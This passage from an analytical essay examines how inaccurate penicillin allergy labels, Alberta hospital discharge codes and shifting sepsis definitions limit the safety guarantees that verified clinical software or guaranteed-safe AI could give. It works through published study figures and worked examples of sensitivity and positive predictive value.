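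Traditionally, specialists prick the skin with the drug before they let a patient swallow it. The PALACE trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2023), examined whether low-risk patients need this step. Of 377 adults whose history suggested a low risk, 187 received penicillin straight away and 190 had skin tests first. One patient in each group had an allergic reaction within an hour. Over the next five days, nine delayed immune reactions occurred in the first group and ten in the second, none of them serious. A European guideline, *ESCMID clinical guidelines on the evaluation and management* (Joean, Sermet, Ashkenazi-Hoffnung and colleagues, 2026), endorsed either giving a supervised dose or removing the label based on the patient's history alone when a true allergy is unlikely.

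Some patients still believe they are allergic after the code is removed. For *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* (2024), Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues telephoned 351 patients who had passed the test, six months after PALACE. Of these, 6.6 percent still considered themselves allergic and 9.7 percent were avoiding penicillin. If patients tell their next clinic that they are allergic, it may well add the label back.

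### The harm from withholding penicillin

Patients who cannot have penicillin often get an antibiotic that acts on a wider range of bacteria. This can favour MRSA, which resists many common antibiotics, and *Clostridium difficile*, which can cause severe diarrhoea after antibiotics kill other gut bacteria. Blumenthal and colleagues used British general practice records to follow 64,141 adults with a new penicillin allergy label and 237,258 similar adults without one for an average of six years. After adjusting for other differences, the study found that labelled patients had a 69 percent higher rate of MRSA and a 26 percent higher rate of *C. difficile*. These increases amount to 49 more MRSA cases and 27 more *C. difficile* cases per 100,000 people a year.

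The labelled patients took about four times as much of two common substitutes, macrolides and clindamycin. The researchers estimated that substitute antibiotics accounted for 55 percent of the extra MRSA risk and 35 percent of the extra *C. difficile* risk. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Still, *A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy* (2025) found the link with MRSA in 11 of 13 studies.

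Substitutes can also harm people directly. English dentists used to give some heart patients a single dose of amoxicillin before treatment, or clindamycin if they had a penicillin allergy. *Incidence and nature of adverse reactions to antibiotics used as endocarditis prophylaxis* (Thornhill et al., 2015) lists 13 reported deaths per million clindamycin prescriptions and none in nearly 3 million amoxicillin prescriptions. Most of the reported clindamycin reactions were *C. difficile* infections.

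The proof about the allergy rule covers none of this. Its specification mentions only penicillin, so a patient's death after an unnecessary course of clindamycin does not violate it.

### Allergies missing from the record

The opposite error, a missing allergy entry, is rarer but can cause harm more suddenly. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) describes a patient at a Madrid hospital who went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin. The patient was known to be allergic, but nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record, so no alert appeared.

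A study compared hospital and primary care records for 223 patients with drug allergies. The allergy was only in the hospital system for 94 patients, only in the primary care system for 36, and only in free text for 5. Both systems had an entry for the other 88, but for 12 of these the two entries named entirely different drugs. A program reading only the hospital system would have found an allergy entry for 82 percent of the patients, and one reading only the primary care system for 56 percent. These figures are not sensitivities, because the study included only patients with an allergy recorded somewhere and did not test whether the allergies were real.

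Staff can also know about an allergy that is missing from the coded field. *When Safety Barriers Fail* (Sakai, Michino and Kamiya, 2026) describes a Japanese case in which a dentist noted that a woman had reacted after taking amoxicillin and paracetamol, but did not enter either drug in the alert field. Before her breast surgery, five other professionals recorded the suspected paracetamol allergy, and a nurse posted warnings on the operating room walls. A temporary anaesthetist who could not open the electronic record gave her paracetamol, and her blood pressure fell until the team could no longer measure it, but she recovered. A program that read only the alert field would have approved both drugs.

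Even perfect records would miss people who have never had a reaction. *Disparities in rate, triggers, and management in pediatric and adult cases* covers 51 children who had anaphylaxis from a drug of any kind at three Canadian emergency departments. Four had a history of drug allergy, and only one of those four reacted to a drug already known to cause their allergy.

### Why clinicians override the alert

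Hospital software usually shows an alert and lets the clinician decide. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of them, including 98.7 percent of the penicillin alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) found that override rates for allergy alerts elsewhere ranged from 46 to 95 percent, and that reviewers judged 63 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

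Many of the Alabama overrides were probably sensible, because in 52 percent of alerts the patient had received the same drug after someone recorded the allergy. But clinicians also overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, which suggests that some were overriding alerts out of habit. They gave "allergy information not correct" as the reason in fewer than one in 200 overrides.

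A proof that the alert always appears therefore guarantees very little about what the patient receives. Making the rule binding would prevent clinicians from correcting for wrong labels, which British doctors often do. In the study by Blumenthal and colleagues, labelled patients still received penicillins at about a third of the rate of other patients. A program that enforced the rule without exception would deny the drug to many people who now take it without trouble.

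Olans and colleagues propose linking the alert to the patient's medication history. The program could then withhold penicillin only if the record has an allergy code and no later course that the patient tolerated. This rule is just as easy to prove and would make better use of the record. But it needs evidence that the patient took the drug without a reaction, which a prescription alone does not provide.

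### The guarantee in numbers

To see what the original rule achieves, suppose that 100,000 patients each have an infection for which penicillin is the best drug. The example needs three figures:

- Six percent of patients have the label, within the usual range of 5 to 8 percent.
- The PPV of the label is 10 percent, at the upper end of the usual estimates.
- The sensitivity of the label is 80 percent, so one in five allergic patients has no label. This is an assumption, because studies mostly test people who have a label.

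The 6,000 labelled patients then include 600 who are allergic. Those 600 are 80 percent of all allergic patients, so 750 people in total are allergic, or 0.75 percent of the population.

| | Allergic | Not allergic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: program withholds penicillin | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| No label: program prescribes penicillin | 150 | 93,850 | 94,000 |
| Total | 750 | 99,250 | 100,000 |

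The program never breaks its rule, yet it prescribes penicillin to 150 allergic patients, most of whom would probably have a rash rather than anaphylaxis.

The program also withholds the better drug from 5,400 people who could have taken it. Without the rule, all 750 allergic patients would receive penicillin, so the rule protects 600 people and needlessly denies penicillin to nine others for each one it protects. If the association that Blumenthal and colleagues found is causal, the 6,000 labelled patients would also have about three more MRSA cases a year, and one or two more *C. difficile* cases, than similar patients without the label.

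The number of dangerous prescriptions depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity. The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities and for a PPV of 25 percent, which is the figure for the Catalan labels as a whole.

| Sensitivity | Dangerous prescriptions per 100,000, PPV 10% | Dangerous prescriptions per 100,000, PPV 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32 | 79 |
| 80% | 150 | 375 |
| 50% | 600 | 1,500 |

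With the number of labels fixed, a higher PPV means that more labelled patients are allergic. If those patients are still 80 percent of all allergic patients, there must also be more allergic patients without a label, which is why more accurate labels go with more dangerous prescriptions.

Testing labelled patients would fix only one of the two errors. Testing all 6,000 would remove 5,400 wrong labels and end the needless restrictions. At the £170 per patient that Sandoe and colleagues report, this would cost about £1 million. But the 150 allergic patients without a label would still receive penicillin, because the clinic would have no reason to test them.

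### Safety for every patient the record allows

A sound over-approximation seems able to protect those 150. The verifier would consider the set C(r) of all actual conditions that a patient with record r could have, instead of trusting the record. The program may take an action on record r only if the action is safe for every x in C(r).

For a patient with a label, C(r) contains both "allergic" and "not allergic", since most labels are wrong but some are right. The program must withhold penicillin because it is unsafe if the patient is allergic. C(r) also contains both for a patient with an empty allergy field, as the Madrid case shows, so the program must withhold penicillin from everyone. The anticoagulant program had the same problem when the model allowed any patient to have any record.

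The same argument applies to clindamycin and every other antibiotic, because a patient can have an unrecorded allergy to any of them. If the specification also requires the program to treat dangerous infections, no program can satisfy it.

Assuming that an empty field means no allergy would remove "allergic" from C(r), and the proof would succeed. But the model would then be unsound, because it would exclude the 150 patients the exercise was meant to protect.

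A supervised test dose is much better evidence than an empty field, but it would not satisfy the strict requirement either. In the PALACE follow-up, 11 of the 351 patients who had passed the test reported an immune reaction, none of them severe, after a later course of penicillin. A patient who passes the test can therefore still react the next time. A doctor can reasonably accept a small risk of a mild rash, but a verifier that has to exclude every unsafe possibility would rule out penicillin for that risk just as it would for a large risk of anaphylaxis.

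### What a limit on the probability needs

A useful guarantee has to allow for some allergic patients among those with an empty field and set an upper limit, q, on their share of that group. In the example, 94 percent of patients have an empty field, so the program gives penicillin to an allergic patient in at most 0.94 × q of cases. If q is 0.3 percent, the limit is 282 per 100,000 patients. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI have this kind of proved upper limit in mind, but someone has to justify the value of q.

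Researchers could estimate q by following patients who have no label and take penicillin. The Californian data come close to this, although some of those patients may have had a label. If every allergy report after a course of amoxicillin or ampicillin were correct, about 0.61 percent of courses would have caused an allergic reaction. If only a quarter were correct, as with the Catalan labels, the figure would be about 0.15 percent, close to the 0.16 percent (150 in 94,000) in the worked example. So the assumed sensitivity of 80 percent is plausible. But the count omits reactions that nobody reported, and a safe limit has to allow for them.

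Even when a study finds no cases of a rare event, the upper limit on its probability is above zero. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p is larger than about 3/n. Finding no deaths in nearly 3 million amoxicillin prescriptions therefore supports an upper limit of about one death per million prescriptions, with 95 percent confidence, if doctors reported every death. Thornhill and colleagues relied on a reporting scheme for suspected drug reactions, so this condition may not hold.

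A limit set in one place may also fail in another. In California, anaphylaxis followed about 0.4 in 100,000 courses of oral penicillins, whereas *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (2024) reports a rate of 18.6 per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at a Saudi institution. The figures cover different drugs and patients, but a program approved using the Californian figure could still be far more dangerous than promised at the Saudi institution. The figures will also change over time. If hospitals follow the European guideline and remove low-risk labels, many people will join the group with an empty allergy field, and a few of them will react again.

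Finally, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. A program that never prescribes penicillin would meet any limit on dangerous prescriptions, so the specification also needs a limit on needless refusals. Suppose a health service accepts dangerous prescriptions for 0.2 percent of patients and needless refusals for 1 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the simple rule meets the first limit, at 0.15 percent, but fails the second, at 5.4 percent. It would meet both after the clinic had tested its labelled patients. If the sensitivity were 50 percent, 0.6 percent of patients would receive dangerous prescriptions, three times the limit, and testing labelled patients would not lower that figure.

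## Hospital discharge codes in Alberta: error rates from two decades of chart review

Hospital diagnosis codes should be more reliable than penicillin allergy labels, which can come from a worried parent and are rarely checked afterwards. In the Canadian province of Alberta, trained clinical coders read each patient's chart after discharge and enter up to 25 diagnoses in a national database. That makes Alberta a reasonable place to look at whether routine coding can support the kind of limit a guarantee needs.

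In *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared these codes with three chart reviews at four Alberta hospitals. The reviews covered 4,008 adults discharged in the first half of 2003, 3,045 in the first half of 2015, and 9,024 between January 2017 and June 2022, which they call the 2022 cohort. Trained nurses searched the notes for 17 comorbidities, conditions that a patient has alongside the main reason for admission, including diabetes, heart failure and depression.

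### What the coders recorded and what they left out

Coders seldom recorded a condition that the nurses could not find. Specificity, the share of patients without a condition whose records correctly omit its code, was at least 97.5 percent for every condition in all three periods. Sensitivity was much lower and tended to fall for every condition except diabetes. A tilde in the table marks a figure calculated from other numbers in the study.

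| Condition | Sensitivity 2003 | Sensitivity 2022 | PPV 2003 | PPV 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 85% | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Metastatic cancer | ~81% | ~75% | 87% | 81% |
| Heart failure | 69% | 53% | ~89% | ~84% |
| Hypertension | ~69% | ~30% | ~93% | ~90% |
| Chronic lung disease | ~53% | ~21% | ~91% | ~89% |
| Kidney disease | ~80% | ~15% | 64% | 96% |
| Paralysis | ~56% | ~12% | 60% | 7% |

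PPV alone can be misleading, as the code for kidney disease shows. Its PPV rose from 64 to 96 percent, which Pan and colleagues suggest may reflect better recognition of the condition. But the nurses found kidney disease in 4.0 percent of patients in 2003 and 13.9 percent in 2022, while the share of patients with the code fell from 5.0 to 2.1 percent. Coders were probably using the code only for the most obvious cases. In 2022, a program that relied on this code to withhold naproxen, which can harm the kidneys, would have missed about six in seven patients with kidney disease.

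In 2022, nurses found metastatic cancer in 5.6 percent of patients, and coders recorded it in 5.2 percent. These counts are close partly because errors cancel out. About a fifth of the patients with the code did not have metastatic cancer according to their charts, and about a quarter of those who had it were not given the code. Pan and colleagues take such close agreement as a sign that the codes are reliable for tracking disease in a population, which seems fair when only the count matters.

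### Why trained coders omit diagnoses

Canadian coding standards require coders to record diabetes whenever the notes document it, but most other comorbidities only under certain conditions. According to *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information* (Lucyk, Tang and Quan, 2017), which draws on interviews with 28 Alberta coders, a comorbidity is significant if it needs treatment beyond maintenance, prolongs the stay by at least 24 hours, or significantly affects the treatment. High blood pressure may not meet this test in a patient who breaks a hip and keeps taking the usual tablets.

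The nurses recorded whether the patient had hypertension, while the coders recorded whether it mattered to the admission. Many of the omissions that lower the measured sensitivity may therefore be correct under the coding rules. Even if a verifier confirmed that a coder had followed every rule, a missing code would be no evidence that the patient's blood pressure was normal.

As in the United States, coders must also go by the physician's words. If a physician notes only a filtration rate that clearly indicates a particular stage of kidney disease, the coder must enter "chronic kidney disease, unspecified". The standards advise coders to return unclear charts to the physician, but Lucyk and colleagues found that urban hospitals strongly discouraged this.

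Coders also have little time for each chart. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* (Eastwood, Southern and colleagues, 2022) gives the productivity target in Calgary as 15.6 minutes per hospital chart. The coders whom Lucyk and colleagues interviewed handled up to 30 inpatient charts a day. They had a monthly deadline that did not apply to physicians, some of whom took up to a year to write the discharge summary. One coder estimated that up to 80 percent of charts arrived without a summary, and another said that incomplete charts lead to incomplete data. Coders rarely had time to revisit a chart when the summary arrived.

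Pan and colleagues think rising patient numbers and limited coding time could be the main reasons for the decline. The coding rules seem to matter too, because coders under the same pressure kept the sensitivity for diabetes at 85 percent or more throughout. Diabetes may also be easier to spot in a chart than a condition like depression. Most likely, hurried coders leave out conditions that the rules allow them to omit.

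Better-qualified coders might not solve the problem. Hennessy and colleagues (2010, cited by Lucyk and colleagues) found no consistent link between the characteristics of Calgary coders and indicators such as the number of diagnoses they coded. In Portugal, only specially trained physicians do the coding. Santos, Pimenta and colleagues surveyed 162 of them for *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?* (2026), and 67 percent reported frequent problems with copied and pasted text in the notes. Sixty-three percent agreed that health professionals are more aware of the need to record the main diagnosis than the secondary ones. Only about 11 percent of those invited replied, so the survey may overrepresent coders with complaints, but they describe much the same difficulties as coders in Alberta.

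### How far two readers agree

Some of the gap between codes and charts comes from differences in judgement. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (2008), two outside coders recoded patients whom a physician had already coded. Both chose the physician's main diagnosis for 34 percent of patients, only one did for 35 percent, and neither did for 31 percent. A patient with pneumonia, respiratory failure and shock has several defensible main diagnoses, so part of this disagreement may be about which to list first. But the coders also disagreed about which codes to use, since all three shared only 18 percent of the codes that any of them chose.

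Training improves agreement between coders. Eastwood and colleagues taught six Calgary coders to use ICD-11, the newest edition of the classification, and had pairs of them code the same charts. After 40 charts, their kappa for the main condition was 0.50, even though the comparison ignored fine detail such as the type of heart attack. After more training and discussion, it reached 0.88 at 60 charts. The coders were learning an unfamiliar system, so the 0.50 probably understates agreement in everyday work. Eastwood and colleagues had no measure of agreement for the hospitals' original ICD-10 codes.

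Chart review depends on judgement too. The nurses in Pan and colleagues' study agreed well, with a kappa above 0.80 for all 17 conditions in the first two reviews and above 0.72 for 15 of them in the third. They needed practice to reach that agreement, and for the 2015 charts Eastwood and colleagues retrained nurses whenever agreement was poor. The nurses spent an average of 14.6 minutes on each chart, slightly less than the coders' target, but they were looking for a fixed list of conditions and did not have to search a classification of more than 12,000 codes.

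Chart reviewers can agree with each other and still apply a questionable definition. The nurses who reviewed the charts found peptic ulcer disease in 2.5 percent of patients in 2003, 32.4 percent in 2015 and 19.1 percent in 2022, while the share of patients with the code stayed near 1 percent. Ulcers probably did not become thirteen times as common in twelve years. Pan and colleagues mention a slight change in the definition between the second and third reviews, but that cannot explain the jump between the first and second. Peptic ulcer also had the lowest sensitivity they report for any condition, 1.3 percent in 2015, which may be due more to the nurses' definition than to the coders.

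The same doubt applies to the overall decline. The patients also changed, with 2.6 percent of the 2003 cohort dying in hospital compared with 7.2 percent of the 2022 cohort. Electronic records may also have given the nurses more text in which to find old diagnoses. But the share of patients coded with hypertension fell from 22.3 to 14.5 percent, and a change in how nurses read charts could not have caused that. Coders almost certainly recorded less, though the exact size of the drop in sensitivity is uncertain.

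### Why codes for rare conditions are often wrong

PPV depends on how common a condition is, as the first section showed, and for rare conditions even a specificity of 99 percent is not enough. Suppose coders record a condition for 70 percent of the patients who have it and for 1 percent of those who do not. Among 10,000 patients, the results depend on how common the condition is:

| Patients with the condition | Correct codes | False codes | PPV |
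|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,400 | 80 | 95% |
| 500 (5%) | 350 | 95 | 79% |
| 100 (1%) | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 7 | about 100 | 7% |

The false codes barely increase from one row to the next, but the correct ones almost disappear.

The PPV of the paralysis code in Alberta fell from 60 percent in 2003 to 7 percent in 2022, partly because paralysis became rarer. The nurses found it in 1.5 percent of patients in 2003 and 0.4 percent in 2022. If coders had kept their 2003 error rates, the lower prevalence would have reduced the PPV to about 28 percent. The rest of the fall came mostly from lower sensitivity. The numbers are small. About 60 patients had the code in 2022, and the nurses found paralysis in about 4 of them, so a program that treated the code as correct would have been wrong about the other 56 or so.

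### Correcting a count

If the error rates are known, one can work back from the number of codes to the number of patients. Let p be the true share of patients with a condition, and c the share who carry its code. The codes come from patients who have the condition and from patients who do not:

c = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen formula:

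p = (c + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For hypertension in the 2022 cohort, c is 14.5 percent, sensitivity is about 29.5 percent and specificity is about 97.5 percent. The formula gives 0.120 / 0.270, or 44.4 percent, which must match the share the nurses found because the error rates come from the same charts. The rates are useful when applied to other patients whose charts nobody has reviewed.

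This correction works only if the error rates still hold. With the 2003 rates, the same 14.5 percent would give a corrected prevalence of 18 to 19 percent, less than half the true figure. When sensitivity is low, a small error in measuring it also changes the estimate substantially. If the sensitivity were 25 percent instead of 29.5, the estimate would rise to 53 percent.

With accurate estimates of the error rates, a health service could use the formula to plan how many blood pressure clinics it needs. The formula would be far less useful to a program deciding about one patient. Suppose the program withholds a decongestant that raises blood pressure from anyone with a hypertension code. Of 1,000 patients like those in the 2022 cohort, 444 have hypertension, but only 131 of those have the code. The formula recovers the total of 444 but doesn't identify any of the other 313. The program approves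 the drug for all 855 patients without the code, including those 313.

A limit on the share of patients at risk, like the one considered for penicillin, might still be a sufficient guarantee, but it must hold for the patients the program treats. In the Alberta figures, a patient without the hypertension code has a 37 percent chance of having hypertension. In a clinic where 60 percent of patients have it, the same error rates would raise that chance to 52 percent. The errors also aren't random, because the rules lead coders to skip conditions that did not affect the stay. Well-controlled hypertension therefore probably goes uncoded more often than average.

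The codes work well for some uses despite these omissions. Pan and colleagues used the 17 conditions to predict which patients would die in hospital, and measured the predictions with the C-statistic, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. For the 2022 cohort, the C-statistic was 0.78 with the codes and 0.81 with the nurses' findings. A hospital could reasonably use the codes to compare death rates between groups of patients, but it would be unsafe to use them as the only check before a prescription.

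### Two codes, or a code and a drug

Researchers who need a reliable list of patients often require more than one piece of evidence for each diagnosis. In theory, this greatly reduces false positives. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and each year coders record it for 80 percent of them and for 2 percent of everyone else. A rule that accepts one year's code has a PPV of 82 percent. If errors in different years were independent, requiring the code in two years would raise the PPV above 99 percent and lower sensitivity from 80 to 64 percent.

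Errors in real records tend to repeat. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, compared requiring one code with requiring two for 23 conditions in the records of a Los Angeles health system. Requiring two codes raised the average PPV only from 90 to 94 percent and removed an average of 38 percent of the patients. For osteoporosis, the PPV was 75 percent under either rule. The record software requires a diagnosis for every order, and there is no code for a condition under investigation, so doctors were entering osteoporosis when they ordered the test for it. A second test could easily produce a second false code. For colon polyps, one code was already right in every chart checked, and the stricter rule discarded 65 percent of the patients for no gain in PPV. Kang and colleagues checked only 20 charts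 per condition under each rule, so the individual percentages are rough.

A drug record can serve as the second piece of evidence. *Cardiovascular Data Quality in the Danish National Patient Registry (1977–2024)*, by Lund, Fuglsang and colleagues, reviews a study of 158 hospital patients coded with shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. The diagnosis was confirmed in 136 of them, a PPV of 86 percent. Also requiring a record of a drug that supports the circulation raised the PPV to 93 percent, but this stricter rule found only 67 of the 136 confirmed cases.

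The same review includes results from Egholm and colleagues (2016), who tried increasingly strict definitions of a heart attack in patients with a stent, a small tube that holds a coronary artery open.

| Definition of a heart attack | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any heart attack code | 42% | 95% |
| Code as the main diagnosis | 70% | 85% |
| Main diagnosis, emergency admission | 81% | 82% |
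| As above, only in hospitals that can image the coronary arteries | 87% | 58% |

The safest definition depends on what the program does with it. A program that blocks a dangerous drug should act on any code, because missing a patient is the more harmful error, while one that starts a risky treatment should require stronger evidence. No single definition will suit both actions if the same code triggers them.

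Looking further back in time has the opposite effect to requiring two codes. When Pan and colleagues counted a hypertension code from any hospital stay in the previous five years, sensitivity rose from about 30 to 52 percent, and PPV fell only from about 90 to 88 percent. This is a worthwhile improvement for a program that blocks drugs, though it still misses nearly half the patients with hypertension.

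Reports of high accuracy often leave out how many patients the codes miss. Practical Dermatology's *Wide Variability in Dermatology ICD Code Validity* (2026) summarises a review in *JAMA Dermatology* of 59 studies of skin conditions. Rules that used several codes, a dermatologist's entry or treatment data often had a positive predictive value (PPV) above 90 percent. Most of the studies measured PPV, but only some measured sensitivity, which is harder to measure. Researchers can find PPV by reading the charts of patients who have the code, but to find sensitivity they must also look for the condition among patients without the code. Sensitivity matters most for a program that blocks dangerous drugs.

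### Rates measured somewhere else

Published error rates, which a hospital without its own chart review might borrow, vary widely. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies. The middle half of the results ran from 44 to 91 percent for sensitivity and from 59 to 91 percent for PPV. The reviewers judged that 45 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias in the reference standard, the evidence used to check the codes.

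Some of the variation comes from which codes researchers count. Thygesen, Christiansen and colleagues (2011), in *The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding*, found a PPV of 98 percent across 19 conditions in northern Denmark, many of them also studied in Alberta. But they checked only the diagnosis listed first for each patient, which gets the most attention, while Pan and colleagues counted every diagnosis on the record.

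Accuracy also depends on the kind of patient. According to Lund and colleagues, the Danish code for a transient ischaemic attack was right for 58 to 68 percent of patients in two studies from the 1990s, but for only 9 percent of children in a later study. The later study covered only 34 children, but a low PPV is expected because the condition is rare at that age. Lund and colleagues also list the type of hospital, inpatient or outpatient care, and the calendar year as influences on accuracy.

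The rates also change in different directions in different places. The PPV of the Danish code for unstable angina, a warning sign of a heart attack, rose from 42 percent among inpatients in 1993–2003 to 88 percent in 2010–2012. Lund and colleagues suggest better tests, clearer definitions and greater awareness of coding as general reasons for such gains, along with a payment system that rewarded fuller coding until 2019. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, sensitivity rose between 1999 and 2003 for 30 of 36 conditions, although the increase was statistically significant for only six. An engineer extrapolating from those results to Alberta would have expected coding to improve, but it got worse.

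Some codes may have no published error rates to use. Campbell and colleagues found no eligible study of the codes for external causes of injury, such as falls and traffic accidents, and only two of the 280 studies in their review came from low- or middle-income countries.

A hospital can measure its own coding error rates, but this takes a long time for rare conditions. At 14.6 minutes per chart, reviewing 3,000 charts takes 730 hours. If 0.4 percent of patients have the condition, as with paralysis in the 2022 cohort, those charts will include about 12 such patients. Even if the coders had recorded the condition for all 12, the hospital could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its coders miss no more than 22 percent of patients who have it.

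## Sepsis codes: one symbol whose meaning changes

Chart reviewers can measure how often a code is wrong only if they agree on how to define the condition. Experts first agreed on a definition of sepsis in 1991 and have revised it twice since. American hospitals, Medicare and researchers still use different versions. The meaning of a sepsis code can therefore change without anyone making a mistake.

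In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A patient with pneumonia or an infected wound may develop dangerously low blood pressure, and then the kidneys or lungs may fail. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, estimated that about 1.7 million adults had sepsis in American hospitals in 2014 and that 270,000 of them died there. No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Among the study's sepsis patients with blood culture results, only 17 percent had a positive result. Doctors have to judge whether the patient has an infection and whether that infection is harming the organs.

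### Three definitions behind one code

A consensus conference in 1991 produced the first definitions of sepsis, according to *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding*. It defined sepsis as an infection with at least two of four signs. *Improving Compliance with the CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle* lists these as a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white cell count. Sepsis that also impaired organ function was called "severe sepsis". A second conference in 2001 kept the two-sign rule, as the criteria in *Evaluation of the Diagnosis and Antibiotic Therapy of Sepsis* show.

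In 2016 a third group dropped the signs. Its definition, Sepsis-3, requires the infection to have led to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors measure this as a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which goes up as organs fail.

A young man with tonsillitis, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100 has sepsis under the older rule but not under Sepsis-3, because his organs are working normally. An older woman with a kidney infection and failing kidneys might have only one of the older rule's four signs, perhaps because she takes a drug that slows her heart. She would have sepsis only under Sepsis-3.

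Coders go by the clinician's diagnosis, so they can correctly give the same code to two different conditions if one doctor uses the older definition and another uses Sepsis-3. The code would not show which definition each doctor used.

Since October 2015, Medicare has required hospitals to report how well they follow a set of early treatment steps, under its own measure, SEP-1. According to *A Sepsis-related Diagnosis Impacts Interventions and Predicts Outcomes for Emergency Patients*, the measure covers patients coded with severe sepsis or septic shock, and those coded simply with sepsis if they meet the 1992 guidelines' definition of severe sepsis. *Sepsis Definitions* criticizes Medicare's definitions for not matching the ones that studies have used since 2001. A hospital whose doctors have adopted Sepsis-3 still has to report under Medicare's older definitions. An insurer that checked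 claims against Sepsis-3 could refuse to pay for a code that was correct under the 1991 definition.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three current definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The definitions were Sepsis-3, a computable version of Medicare's rule, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to track sepsis. The Adult Sepsis Event requires several days of antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction.

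| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Of these, seen only in the emergency department | Typical onset after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 374 | 4.1 hours |
| Medicare's SEP-1 rule | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 44 | 5.8 hours |
| CDC's Adult Sepsis Event | Public health tracking | 3,881 (2.0%) | 6 | 1.7 hours |

### Codes rose while clinical sepsis stayed level

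Rhee and colleagues tested whether sepsis was becoming more common, as billing data suggested, by applying one fixed clinical rule to records from 409 American hospitals. Under this rule, an early form of the CDC's definition, a patient had sepsis if staff had drawn a blood culture, given new antibiotics for at least four days (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and recorded a sign of acute organ dysfunction. Such signs included starting a ventilator and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In 2014, 6.0 percent of 2.9 million adult hospital stays met the rule.

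Only some of the hospitals had older data. The trend analysis covered at least 84 hospitals a year and 7.8 million stays between 2009 and 2014. It compared the clinical rule with the two explicit codes in use at the time, one for severe sepsis and one for septic shock.

| | Clinical rule | Explicit codes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in incidence per year | +0.6% (not significant) | +10.3% |
| Change in hospital death rate per year | −3.3% | −7.0% |
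| Change in rate of death or discharge to a hospice per year | −1.3% (not significant) | −4.5% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 32% |
| PPV | 70% | 75% |

The last two rows come from a separate check in which physicians reviewed 510 charts using Sepsis-3 criteria. The clinical rule's sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from 53 to 92 percent, but the researchers applied the same rule every year, which matters more for measuring a trend.

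An increase of 10.3 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over five years. More complete coding of the same patients explains only part of this increase. Among patients who met the clinical rule, the share with an explicit code rose by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 30.5 percent. If the number of such patients was stable, most of the additional codes must have gone to people who did not meet the rule. This inference is rough because the mix of hospitals changed over the period, but it fits Rhee and colleagues' explanation that clinicians were recognising milder cases.

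Adding milder cases also makes treatment look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients carry the code and 20 of them die. The next year, another 100 similar patients receive equally good care and 20 die, but doctors also use the code for 40 patients with milder illness, 2 of whom die. The death rate among coded patients falls from 20 to about 16 percent, although no patient's chance of survival has improved.

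The usual explanations for the rise are awareness campaigns and payment incentives. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that clinicians and coders were becoming more alert to sepsis while payment rules rewarded them for recording more severe illness. *Sepsis in silico* (2025) reports that codes for the infections that typically cause sepsis stayed level or declined while sepsis codes rose, which is hard to reconcile with a real epidemic. Medicare's reporting rule cannot explain a rise that ended in 2014, but it has since given hospitals another reason to care who gets the code, because it determines which patients count towards their results.

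*Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (2025) reviewed 10,334 charts and found 1,310 patients who met the older criteria for severe sepsis. Doctors had documented the illness as sepsis for 88.9 percent of the patients who were coded as having severe sepsis, but for only 29 percent of those who were not. A campaign that persuades doctors to write "sepsis" instead of "pneumonia with kidney failure" would therefore raise the number of codes even if the patients were the same.

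The drift can also go the other way. In Hong Kong, sepsis identified by clinical criteria rose 2.8 percent a year between 2009 and 2018, while sepsis identified by explicit codes fell 4.0 percent a year, according to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*. An engineer therefore could not correct for drift by assuming that coded cases always grow faster than clinical ones.

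### What the Epic sepsis model learned

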